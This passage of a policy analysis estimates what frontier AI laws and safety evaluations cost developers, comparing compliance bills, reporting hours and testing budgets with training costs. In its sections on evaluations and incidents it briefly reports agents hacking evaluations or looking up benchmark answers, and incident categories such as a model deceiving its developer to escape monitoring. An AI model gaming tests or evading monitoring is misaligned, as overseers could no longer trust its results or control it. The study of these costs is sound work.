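At $2 an hour the run costs about $14 million, and the $1.07 million compliance bill is 7.6% of that. This is eighteen times the published 0.42%, for the same compliance work. Utilisation of 40% is on the high side. At the 25% used earlier for the threshold runs, the same training costs $22 million and the bill is just under 5% of that. Using amortised cost would raise the percentage, since Cottier and colleagues found that rental estimates were on average about twice as high as amortised ones.

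Other estimates of training costs are much closer to the rental figures than to The Future Society's €234 million. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training a model at the 10^25 threshold at "tens of millions of Euros". *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) uses around $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, compared with $140 million from the rental calculation. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the California bill written before it passed, cites an estimate by Heim and Koessler of $70 million in mid-2024. The compliance cost for 10^26 FLOP, about $1.54 million, is 1.1% of the $140 million and 2.2% of the $70 million.

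According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and capacity without a long contract sold out. One-year contracts are the better guide to the cost of a large training run, because a developer needs thousands of connected chips for months. Prices without a commitment vary far more. Spheron found rates from $2.20 to $12.29 an hour in July 2026, while Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, cites a market median near $3.39. Both sources are tied to companies that rent out chips. Amazon charges $5.97 an hour for H100s reserved and paid for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated 2026).

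| H100 price per hour | Cost of a 10^25 run | Bill as a share | Cost of a 10^26 run | Bill as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $12 million | 9.0% | $119 million | 1.3% |
| $2.00 (reference price) | $14 million | 7.6% | $140 million | 1.1% |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | $16 million | 6.5% | $165 million | 0.9% |
| $3.39 (median without a commitment, 2026) | $24 million | 4.5% | $237 million | 0.6% |
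| $5.97 (Amazon, reserved and prepaid) | $42 million | 2.6% | $418 million | 0.4% |

Higher chip prices reduce compliance cost as a share of training cost, as they did with Anthropic's accounts. At the March 2026 contract price, the share at the EU threshold is between 6% and 7%.

The rental price of one run understates the cost of developing a model because it leaves out earlier experiments and all staff, whereas the purchase price overstates it. The Future Society's investment figure includes a year of staff costs, so part of the gap between 0.42% and 7.6% comes from leaving staff out. Adding the same staff cost, about $45 million, to the rental price gives a third denominator. The table shows how much the compliance cost would have to grow to reach 5% of each denominator. The 5% figure has no special standing in law or economics and is used only for comparison.

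| Training compute and bill | Denominator | Amount | Bill as a share | Growth needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, $0.90 million | The Future Society's investment | $66 million | 1.34% | 3.7 times |
| | Rental plus staff | $46 million | 1.9% | 2.6 times |
| | Rental only | $1.4 million | 64% | already above |
| 10^25 FLOP, $1.07 million | The Future Society's investment | $255 million | 0.42% | 12 times |
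| | Rental plus staff | $59 million | 1.8% | 2.8 times |
| | Rental only | $14 million | 7.6% | already above |
| 10^26 FLOP, $1.54 million | The Future Society's investment | $2.2 billion | 0.07% | 70 times |
| | Rental plus staff | $185 million | 0.8% | 6 times |
| | Rental only | $140 million | 1.1% | 4.5 times |

The 64% at 10^24 FLOP is arithmetically correct, but it applies only if a developer with a $1.4 million training run buys the full compliance programme designed for GPT-4's makers, which is unlikely. Still, a fixed compliance cost can be a large share of the cost of a cheap training run, which affects smaller developers.

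At 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, compliance cost is a small share of training cost whichever denominator is used, but the margin for error varies. Compliance would have to cost about $108 million to reach 5% of the purchase-based investment, enough to employ roughly 340 extra evaluators for a year at The Future Society's average salary. To reach 5% of the rental price, it would have to cost $7 million, or about 20 extra evaluators. The omitted safeguards and security would have to be very expensive to push the share above 5% of the purchase-based investment, but fairly ordinary spending on them could push it above 5% of the rental price.

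In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects compliance costs to be a small fraction of the overall cost of frontier development, but gives no calculation. Overall cost is a broader measure than the rental price, with or without staff. If final runs make up a tenth of R&D compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, a $14 million run implies $140 million of R&D compute, and the compliance bill is about 0.8% of that. Belfield's claim therefore holds for the costs that The Future Society counted, even at the EU threshold.

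### Later estimates for the enacted laws

There seems to be no equally detailed public estimate of the cost of complying with the enacted EU duties or California's SB 53. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that the EU's Code of Practice gives no figure. The Code states only that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". Published figures are usually for high-risk systems. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that one such system would cost roughly $600,000 to bring into compliance and $100,000 a year afterwards. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites a 2021 estimate that the Act could add up to 17% to the cost of an AI system. A percentage for an ordinary commercial system cannot be applied to a frontier model, which costs far more to build and is subject to different duties.

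*SB 53 FAQs* argues that the marginal cost of SB 53 should be minimal for a company that already complies with similar bills in New York and Michigan. The same may be true of any one of these laws if the company already complies with the others. But a developer still has to build its first safety framework, and the argument does not include an estimate of that cost.

The Future Society's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of complying with SB 53. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 omits the annual third-party audits and pre-training safety procedures that SB 1047 would have required. Removing external evaluation from the estimated cost for a 10^26 FLOP model leaves about $1.1 million for internal evaluations, documentation and quality management, or 0.8% of the $140 million rental price. If the developer would have run the internal evaluations anyway, the added cost is only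 about $390,000, or 0.3%. Illinois's audit requirement would add external costs again. Because these figures rely on European assumptions about staff and paperwork, they indicate only the scale of the cost and cannot replace an estimate based on the Californian text.

A later estimate of a different kind covers New York's RAISE Act. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would spend on compliance. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, opposed the bill.

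His article gives hours without converting them into money. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) lists wages that can be used to convert them. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a Californian government study, the first year of compliance costs between $108,000 and $283,000. At $395, its market rate for outside software engineers, the first year costs between $423,000 and $1.1 million. The full range is 0.1% to 0.8% of the cost of a $140 million training run.

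These results overlap with the adapted figures for SB 53, but the two calculations count different work. The Future Society's evaluation team for a 10^26 FLOP model would spend about 4,600 hours on testing alone, more than the highest total for RAISE. The RAISE hours seem to cover mainly paperwork. For example, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unsigned and unverified document produced with Anthropic's Claude, includes 200 to 300 hours for documents and records of tests and 300 to 400 for dealing with auditors, but has no entry for running the tests or for the auditors' fees.

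The estimates from Rinehart's models are also based on an earlier version of the bill, which required yearly audits that the amended law does not. The earlier version also used compute to define the large developers subject to the full duties. The 2026 amendment replaced that definition with the $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, even the highest first-year estimate of $1.1 million is 0.2% of revenue.

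## Official and simulated estimates of documentation and reporting hours

Governments usually estimate the cost of paperwork with a short formula:

cost = number of respondents × hours per respondent × hourly wage

A respondent is any company or person that has to supply the information. California commissioned an estimate of this kind for new privacy rules, and Rinehart describes how its economists did it. After talking to people in industry, they assumed that a required risk assessment would take 120 hours. They averaged the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61) to get $56.40, so one assessment costs a business $6,768. If half of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law have to do one, the total cost in the first year is $177 million.

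The number of hours is the weak point in these estimates because it often comes from an official's personal judgement. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates. According to Rinehart, agencies had not converted hours into dollars in 76 of them. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies also do little to check an estimate once companies start filling in the forms.

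### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a reporting rule for frontier AI but never finalized it. The rule covered training runs above 10^26 operations and very large computing clusters, including any planned for the next six months. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), companies would email BIS a notice every quarter. BIS would reply with questions about the training, its security, ownership of the model weights and red-teaming results. Companies would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete reply and seven days to clarify an answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for another seven quarters.

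BIS estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, or about two and a half full-time jobs. It did not break this down by task or give a cost in dollars. It estimated that "between zero and 15" companies were above the thresholds, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. Each would spend an average of 333 hours a year if there were 15 companies and 1,000 if there were five, so the official estimate for a single company is uncertain by at least a factor of three, even if the total is right.

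The 5,000 hours cover only reporting. The rule would have required companies to report the results of any red-teaming they did, but not to do any.

According to Rinehart, three trade associations (the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association) argued in their comments on the proposal that 5,000 hours significantly underestimated the burden of quarterly reporting. Their objection is plausible, because BIS did not limit its questions to the listed topics and a company could not know in advance how many it would get. But Rinehart cites no alternative figure from any of them, so it is unclear how far too low they thought the estimate was.

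Omaar objected on other grounds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. She argued that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects.

Rinehart reports one dollar figure, from Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, who told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. At a lawyer's wage of $100.61 an hour, that would pay for about 5,700 to 8,100 hours of work at one company, more than BIS expected for the whole industry. Pundi X helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so Wan's estimate is probably not based on experience of frontier development.

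### Chatbots as compliance officers

Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer at a company covered by the Commerce rule. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. He compared these with the official estimate of 333 hours per company, which divides the total among 15 companies. Claude's estimate is more than three times that, but close to the 1,000 hours per company that results from dividing the same total among five. The three estimates average 600 hours, which matches the official total if there are about eight companies.

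Rinehart concluded that official sources systematically underestimate compliance costs. His results support this better for California's privacy rules than for the Commerce rule. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours for the first year of the privacy rules' risk assessments, compared with the official 120, while ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. All three chatbots' estimates for later years were also higher than the state's. For the Commerce rule, one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure and another's was only 14% above it.

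The RAISE estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year came from a later repeat of this exercise. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be in practice. But the chatbots may simply have counted different tasks. He noted that in the earlier exercise, Claude listed more kinds of work than the other chatbots, particularly in staff training and technical evaluation. Claude also gave the highest estimate for the Commerce rule.

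Agreement among all the chatbots would not have validated their estimates. None of them had time sheets from a frontier developer. Several estimates are more reliable than one only if their errors are independent, but developers train chatbots on much of the same public text, including law firms' summaries and earlier government estimates, so the chatbots can make the same mistakes. A chatbot that had read the Commerce proposal may also have started from its 5,000-hour figure.

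A 2024 study by Park and colleagues inspired Rinehart's exercise. They interviewed 1,052 real people, used language models to simulate them, and measured how well the simulations reproduced their attitudes and behaviour. Rinehart interviewed no compliance officers and had no real hours to compare with the chatbots' answers. He calls all such estimates "heroic" and offers the chatbots' answers as a gut check.

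The exercise is useful as a rough check because it produces a list of tasks that a compliance officer could correct and suggests that the paperwork would take one company hundreds or a few thousand hours a year. It also casts doubt on the assumption that costs fall steeply after the first year. California's economists expected later years to cost 15% to 30% as much as the first. For RAISE, the chatbots' lowest estimates (1,070 hours in the first year, then 280 a year) put later years at 26% of the first year's hours, and their highest (2,810, then 1,600) put them at 57%, although the figures in each pair may come from different chatbots.

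The chatbots' estimates of RAISE hours no longer match the law. The 2026 amendments removed the yearly audit and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also added transparency reports, quarterly risk summaries and a disclosure statement, and the chatbots had not estimated hours for any of these. The total under the amended law could therefore be higher or lower than their estimates.

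### From hours to money

The table converts the estimates into dollars at three hourly rates. The lowest is the California wage for lawyers. The other two are rates for outside contractors, $148 for cybersecurity consultants and $395 for front-end software engineers, which Rinehart took from a website where contractors report their pay. The last column compares the cost with the $500 million revenue threshold.

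| Hours in a year | At $100.61 | At $148 | At $395 | Share of $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 (Commerce rule, 15 companies) | $34,000 | $49,000 | $132,000 | 0.01% to 0.03% |
| 1,140 (Commerce rule, highest chatbot answer) | $115,000 | $169,000 | $450,000 | 0.02% to 0.09% |
| 2,810 (RAISE bill, highest first-year answer) | $283,000 | $416,000 | $1.1 million | 0.06% to 0.22% |
| 28,100 (ten times the RAISE answer) | $2.8 million | $4.2 million | $11.1 million | 0.57% to 2.2% |

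The lawyer's wage is probably too low for this work because it leaves out benefits and office costs, and frontier developers pay well above the state average. Outside counsel can charge far more than any rate in the table. At a hypothetical $1,500 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost $4.2 million, or 0.8% of the revenue threshold.

The paperwork becomes a noticeable expense only when both the hours and the hourly rate are far above the estimates. Ten times the highest RAISE answer is the work of about 14 full-time employees. Buying all those hours at $395 each would cost $11.1 million, which is 2.2% of revenue for a company with exactly $500 million in revenue and 0.09% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025.

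*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. A company's 1,000 employees would work about 2 million hours a year, and 2,810 hours of RAISE paperwork would be 0.14% of that. On this comparison, the paperwork would add about a tenth to the regulatory work that an average firm of that size already does.

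### What the documents involve

The transparency report is probably the required document that adds the least work for a developer that already publishes system cards. Every frontier developer has to state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. In New York, as in California, a system card or model card containing this information is enough, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's client alert. For developers that already publish these cards, the added work is mostly checking that the card covers every required item.

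This cost grows with the number of releases, because substantially modified versions also need a report. Spending 500 extra hours on each report would be a lot for a document the developer already writes. Even at that rate, a developer that released ten new or modified models in a year would spend 5,000 extra hours, or about $503,000 at the lawyer's wage.

Incident reports are short. New York's must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement" and say whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster. Writing the report takes little time compared with finding out what happened, which a developer would usually want to do anyway. Meeting the 72-hour deadline may cost more than writing the report, because a developer needs someone on call, including at weekends, who can decide whether an event qualifies. One extra full-time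 lawyer for this would add about 2,000 hours a year, or $201,000, even if no incident occurred.

The number of reports depends on how an incident is defined. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a July 2025 draft of SB 53 lists as incidents the theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, harmful loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. According to the California Legislature, later amendments limited some of these categories to incidents that cause harm. This reduces the number of reports, but staff still have to examine near misses to know that they fall outside the definition.

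Record-keeping costs come mainly from redactions, because lawyers and engineers have to agree on what to remove each time a developer publishes a document. Storing the original text for five years costs almost nothing. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but California requires them to describe and justify each redaction. The late amendments to SB 53 saved some of this work by letting developers send summaries of their internal-use risks to the state confidentially instead of publishing the assessments.

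The nearest official EU figure appears to be in the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for high-risk AI systems. Its €30,000 total covers five requirements, including human oversight and accuracy, although The Future Society used it as the figure for documentation. Documentation and record-keeping account for only about €4,400 of the total, which would pay for just under 50 hours at the lawyer's wage. The assessment predates the EU's duties for general-purpose models and does not cover reports of serious incidents, so it cannot be used to estimate either.

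### State budgets and New York's fee

The official fiscal analyses of SB 53 estimate only the cost to the state, not what developers will pay. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards on eight staff and outside consultants to handle incident reports, investigate and enforce the law. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeated these figures in September. It also quoted a letter in which the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, called the requirements "minimal" compared with what companies already did voluntarily. The quoted text gives no hours or costs.

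By then the figures were out of date, because amendments on 5 September had moved incident reporting from the Department of Justice to the Office of Emergency Services. Nobody had estimated that office's costs. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the emergency office, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The Department of Justice still asked for eight positions and $2.2 million. Together the two requests come to ten positions and $2.8 million.

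California planned to pay for these positions from its general budget, so taxpayers would pay for them. New York's statute, as published by the New York State Senate, instead charges large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the law. That clause sets no amount. If New York's office cost as much as California's ten proposed positions and five developers shared the bill equally, each would pay about $560,000 a year. That is twice the cost of 2,810 hours at the lawyer's wage, so the fee could be a developer's largest administrative cost in New York, though it would be only 0.11% of $500 million in revenue.

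Each developer's share of the fee would fall if more developers paid it and rise if the office grew. Cooley notes that the office can also write new rules, including further reporting requirements. Developers would then pay for both the extra paperwork and the staff who read it.

### Overlapping laws and shared wording

A developer can reuse its Californian framework in New York and send the same quarterly summary to both regulators. If complying with the first law takes 2,810 hours, and the second adds 10% (an illustrative figure) for separate filings and the disclosure statement, complying with both takes about 3,100 hours. Counting the full 2,810 hours for each law would give 5,620.

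Both laws also let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule, if the state regulator accepts the rule, and send the state a copy. That would cut the duplicate work further, but Congress or a federal agency would have to create such a rule first.

Shared wording saves less when deadlines differ. A developer operating in both states has to prepare for New York's 72-hour deadline, so California's 15 days are of little practical use. Shared wording also doesn't reduce legal exposure, because a false statement in a single framework could violate both laws and lead to a penalty in each state. The savings would also shrink if the two regulators came to interpret the same words differently.

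### Automating the paperwork

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will make many of these tasks cheaper. Its two authors say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI. They expect AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, to track changes in the law, file transparency reports, watch for incidents and correspond with regulators. If they are right, estimates based on today's staff hours will be too high for later years.

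The paper also names three kinds of cost that automation would not remove. AI agents cannot physically guard a data centre, some red-teaming inherently requires people, and automation cannot shorten a waiting period set by law, such as a six-month delay before a developer may release a model's weights. The argument is a forecast, and the paper does not measure savings at any frontier developer.

Documentation is a good candidate for automation, since much of it involves rearranging information the developer already has. But people still have to check the result, because a materially false statement can bring a penalty, and the time spent checking limits the hours that automation saves. Checking matters most where a model helps write the assessment of its own risks, such as whether it deceives its developer.

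Those savings would also be small for a large developer. Removing 90% of the 2,810 hours would save about $254,000 at the lawyer's wage, or 0.05% of $500 million in revenue. Automating testing could reduce total compliance costs more, and the paper predicts that AI systems will take over some evaluations and red-teaming. Cheaper drafting might increase paperwork if regulators responded by requiring more.

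The paper proposes using this trend to decide when a law takes effect. In its example, a law on exporting dangerous models would start only once a tool could identify the models the law covers for at most $10,000 each, with error rates of no more than 1%. This "automatability trigger" would cap the cost of that task for every company, including small ones. The paper acknowledges that dangerous models might be developed before the tool is. The state laws on frontier AI contain no such trigger, and their duties begin on fixed dates.

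## What safety evaluations and red-teaming cost in practice

The estimates of hours spent on reporting don't include the tests that the reports describe. A safety evaluation has five main costs: building the tasks, paying human experts, running the model, having staff interpret the results, and repeating the work for the next model. Most public cost figures come from universities and non-profits, which pay list price for access to models. Developers can run their own models for less, so these figures probably overstate developers' computing costs.

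### Running the model

Many evaluations now test AI agents, which take dozens of steps on each task and use more computing with every step. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800. None of the nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers weapons or cyberattacks, but tests of those abilities use computing in the same way.

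The costs behind these averages vary widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the price of running each of about 15 benchmarks once. The table shows five of these benchmarks, plus a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web research | $8 to $2,829 |
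| RE-Bench | 7 AI research problems | $140 to $840, chips only |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 unsolved mathematics problems | about $20,000 |

A higher price does not guarantee a better measurement. On one web benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 to run and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. The difference came partly from the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) re-examined seven benchmarks, comparing each cheaper agent with the next more accurate one. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

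Repeating the tests reduces that noise, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of runs. Hugging Face calculates that running everything in Kapoor and colleagues' study eight times would cost about $320,000.

The mathematics benchmark shows why it is expensive to establish that a model cannot do something. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It solved two, and the other 66 attempts used up their budgets. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the number of solved problems to five and the total cost to over $220,000. The 14 successful attempts cost at most about $5,400 in total, so almost all the money was spent on failed attempts.

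If a model fails to complete a cyberattack in a safety evaluation, it may lack the ability, or it may have needed more computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, found that tests with modest computing limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limits also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much to spend on computing power before they accept a failure as evidence of safety.

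### Building the tasks

Setting up a single existing benchmark could take a person-week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for the purpose. Designing a new test for a dangerous capability takes much more work, because specialists first have to figure out how an attacker might use a model.

An EU tender gives a market price for that work. The European AI Office offered €9.08 million in six lots for technical help with assessing general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover one kind of risk and pay for risk-modelling workshops and the development of evaluations. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists €1.8 million for the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and €2 million for the lot on cyberattacks.

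A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, won the first of these. The consortium will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio, a member of the consortium, will develop the biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). The Commission pays for this work, so it is not a compliance cost for developers, but those commissioning similar tests might pay prices of the same order.

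Tasks also become less useful as models improve and solutions spread. All 68 problems in the mathematics benchmark were unsolved in August 2026. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI. Safety test builders have to replace tasks for the same reasons, and can divide the cost among only the models released before the tasks become too easy.

### Human baselines and laboratory trials

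A model's score means more when evaluators know how well people do on the same tasks. Epoch AI received $70,000 in March 2025 to hold a tournament for mathematicians and do other testing on its FrontierMath benchmark, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*. RE-Bench, which measures whether agents can do AI research, used 71 attempts by human experts, each limited to eight hours. If every attempt took the full eight hours, the total would be 568 hours, or about $84,000 at the $148 an hour that cybersecurity consultants charge. The chips for one agent's pass through the benchmark cost at most $840. But a benchmark's developer pays for the human baseline only once and can compare many models with it.

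Biology tests may need people in a laboratory, because a model that answers questions well might still be little help with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first received four hours of training in using the models. They then worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together represent reverse genetics, a set of techniques that can rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

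If each participant in such a trial worked 20 hours a week at $30 an hour, wages would come to about $730,000. If laboratories, materials and supervisors cost twice as much as wages, the total would be about $2.2 million. One trial can test several developers' models, as this one did, so the developers could share the cost. But this trial tested models from mid-2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, so a trial of this kind is too slow to repeat for every release.

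### Interpreting the results

Evaluators have to read the logs of what an agent did, because a score can be too high or too low. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search their agents' logs and found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. They also found that one scaffold had leaked data to the agents, and had to discard results they had already paid for. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found similar cheating in its own tests. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes some apparently successful runs on long tasks in which the agent had hacked the evaluation.

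This work needs skilled staff. METR's 2024 tax filing, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists technical staff who earned about $145,000 to $268,000 including pay from related organisations, or roughly $2,800 to $5,200 a week before benefits and office costs. Frontier developers generally pay more, and the estimate below assumes $10,000 a week including overheads.

### Outside testers who charge little or nothing

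The fees that developers pay to outside red-teamers are mostly private. The Future Society's figure of $3,000 a day for an expert is an assumption rather than a record of payments. Companies also recruit testers through data-work platforms and through bug bounties, which pay people for finding ways around a model's safeguards. Because bounties reward successful attacks, the amount paid is a poor measure of how many hours people spent trying.

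Donors or taxpayers pay for some of the most important testing, so its cost never appears in a developer's accounts. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on salaries. Donations made up 99.7% of its $13.6 million revenue, and its filing shows no income from providing services. METR nevertheless examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, and evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. PulseAugur, an automated news aggregator, reports that METR will receive about $17 million from a philanthropic award shared with the research institute RAND.

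Benchmark builders depend on donors too. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists $600,000 in funding in July 2026 specifically for computing, enough for about 30 passes through the Erdős problems at $20,000 each.

AISI has a much larger budget. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which funds it, planned £66 million for 2025/26 ($86 million at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound) and £60 million for each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). If the UK recovered the 2025/26 budget from five developers in equal shares, as New York does with the costs of its oversight office, each would pay about $17 million a year. This would overstate the cost of AISI's testing, because AISI also does research that no single release requires. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, awarded SecureBio a contract for biological evaluations before the EU did.

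A developer can therefore pay almost nothing for outside testing, even when the testing is expensive. A law that required developers to pay for the same work would raise their costs without adding any tests. Free testing still takes up a developer's time. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic probing the software that monitors its agents, and Anthropic had to provide access to its internal systems.

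### The tests behind one release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June, runs to more than 300 pages. Its contents list includes at least 40 distinct safety tests:

- 4 of cyber capabilities;
- 9 of harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias and elections;
- 7 of whether people can misuse or hijack the model when it acts as an agent;
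- 15 of honesty, recklessness and other aspects of alignment;
- 5 of its ability to evade safeguards.

The count excludes the biological and chemical evaluations, automated audits of the model's behaviour, and work on its internal processes. It also excludes about 50 benchmarks of ordinary capabilities such as coding and finance, which Anthropic would want for marketing even if it had no safety duties.

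Outside organisations also helped assess the model. METR tested its ability to do AI research, and Andon Labs examined its alignment. AISI contributed to the assessment of cyber capability, the strength of safeguards, alignment, and how far people can monitor the model's reasoning. Anthropic ran an external bug bounty.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation for GPT-6 Astra that used more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal coding work. The simulation would cost about $100,000 at $1.84 a task, the average in Kapoor and colleagues' study, or $1.7 million at $32 a task, the highest price for SWE-bench Verified Mini.

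### A low and a high estimate

The table uses these quantities to estimate the cost of testing one frontier model. The low case assumes 40 automated tests at $500 per run, which matches the "several hundred dollars" that *EarlyEval* (2026) gives for one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems. The low case also assumes four runs of each test, the number that Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives for its set of open problems. The high case uses PaperBench's price and eight runs.

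| Item | Low case | Cost | High case | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 40 tests, 4 runs, $500 a run | $0.08 million | 40 tests, 8 runs, $9,500 a run | $3.0 million |
| Simulated work | 54,000 tasks at $1.84 | $0.10 million | 54,000 tasks at $32 | $1.7 million |
| New tasks | 10 person-weeks | $0.10 million | A quarter of the EU's two priced lots | $1.0 million |
| Outside experts | 50 days at $3,000 | $0.15 million | 900 days at $3,000 | $2.7 million |
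| Laboratory trial | None for this model | $0 | One trial | $2.2 million |
| Developer's staff | 10 people for 6 weeks | $0.60 million | 60 people for 12 weeks | $7.2 million |
| **Total** | | **$1.0 million** | | **$18 million** |

The numbers of staff, weeks and expert days are assumptions. The estimate also assigns a quarter of the cost of the EU lots to one model, on the assumption that four releases share the new tasks. Staff is the largest cost in both cases, so the estimate would change most if a developer disclosed how many people work on testing.

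The estimated cost of testing one model is between 0.02% and 0.36% of OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024, and it would have to be $50 million to reach 1%. The estimate includes staff and outside fees, but the $5 billion covers only computing. The computing for tests, shown in the first two rows, is at most 0.1% of R&D compute. The full estimate is 0.7% to 13% of the $140 million rental price of a single 10^26 FLOP training run.

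Two outside figures suggest the range is plausible. A FAR.AI talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough and timely evaluation costs "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". METR spent $8.2 million in total in 2024, which is near the middle of the range. The high case would fund METR at that level for more than two years, so it is a generous allowance for one release.

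A law probably adds much less cost than this, because much of Anthropic's testing follows its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates the state laws. The estimate omits the cost of fixing problems and running safeguards after release. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have it use tools, at what the company calls "significant compute cost". That expense grows with the number of users, so it can't be estimated from the cost of testing before release.

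### Longer tasks

The price of testing the best available model is rising even though AI is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined the prices of tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for a model, with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell about five- to tenfold a year. But the cost of running the record-setting model rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

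The upper end of that range is uncertain because the frontier samples in the paper's regressions contain only five to seven data points per benchmark, and the data end in November 2025. Rising prices also matter less when research budgets are growing. Anthropic's computing costs more than quadrupled in a year, so a threefold rise in testing prices would reduce testing's share of spending. If testing prices rose eighteenfold and R&D compute quadrupled each year for two years, test compute in the high case would grow from 0.1% to about 1.9% of R&D compute.

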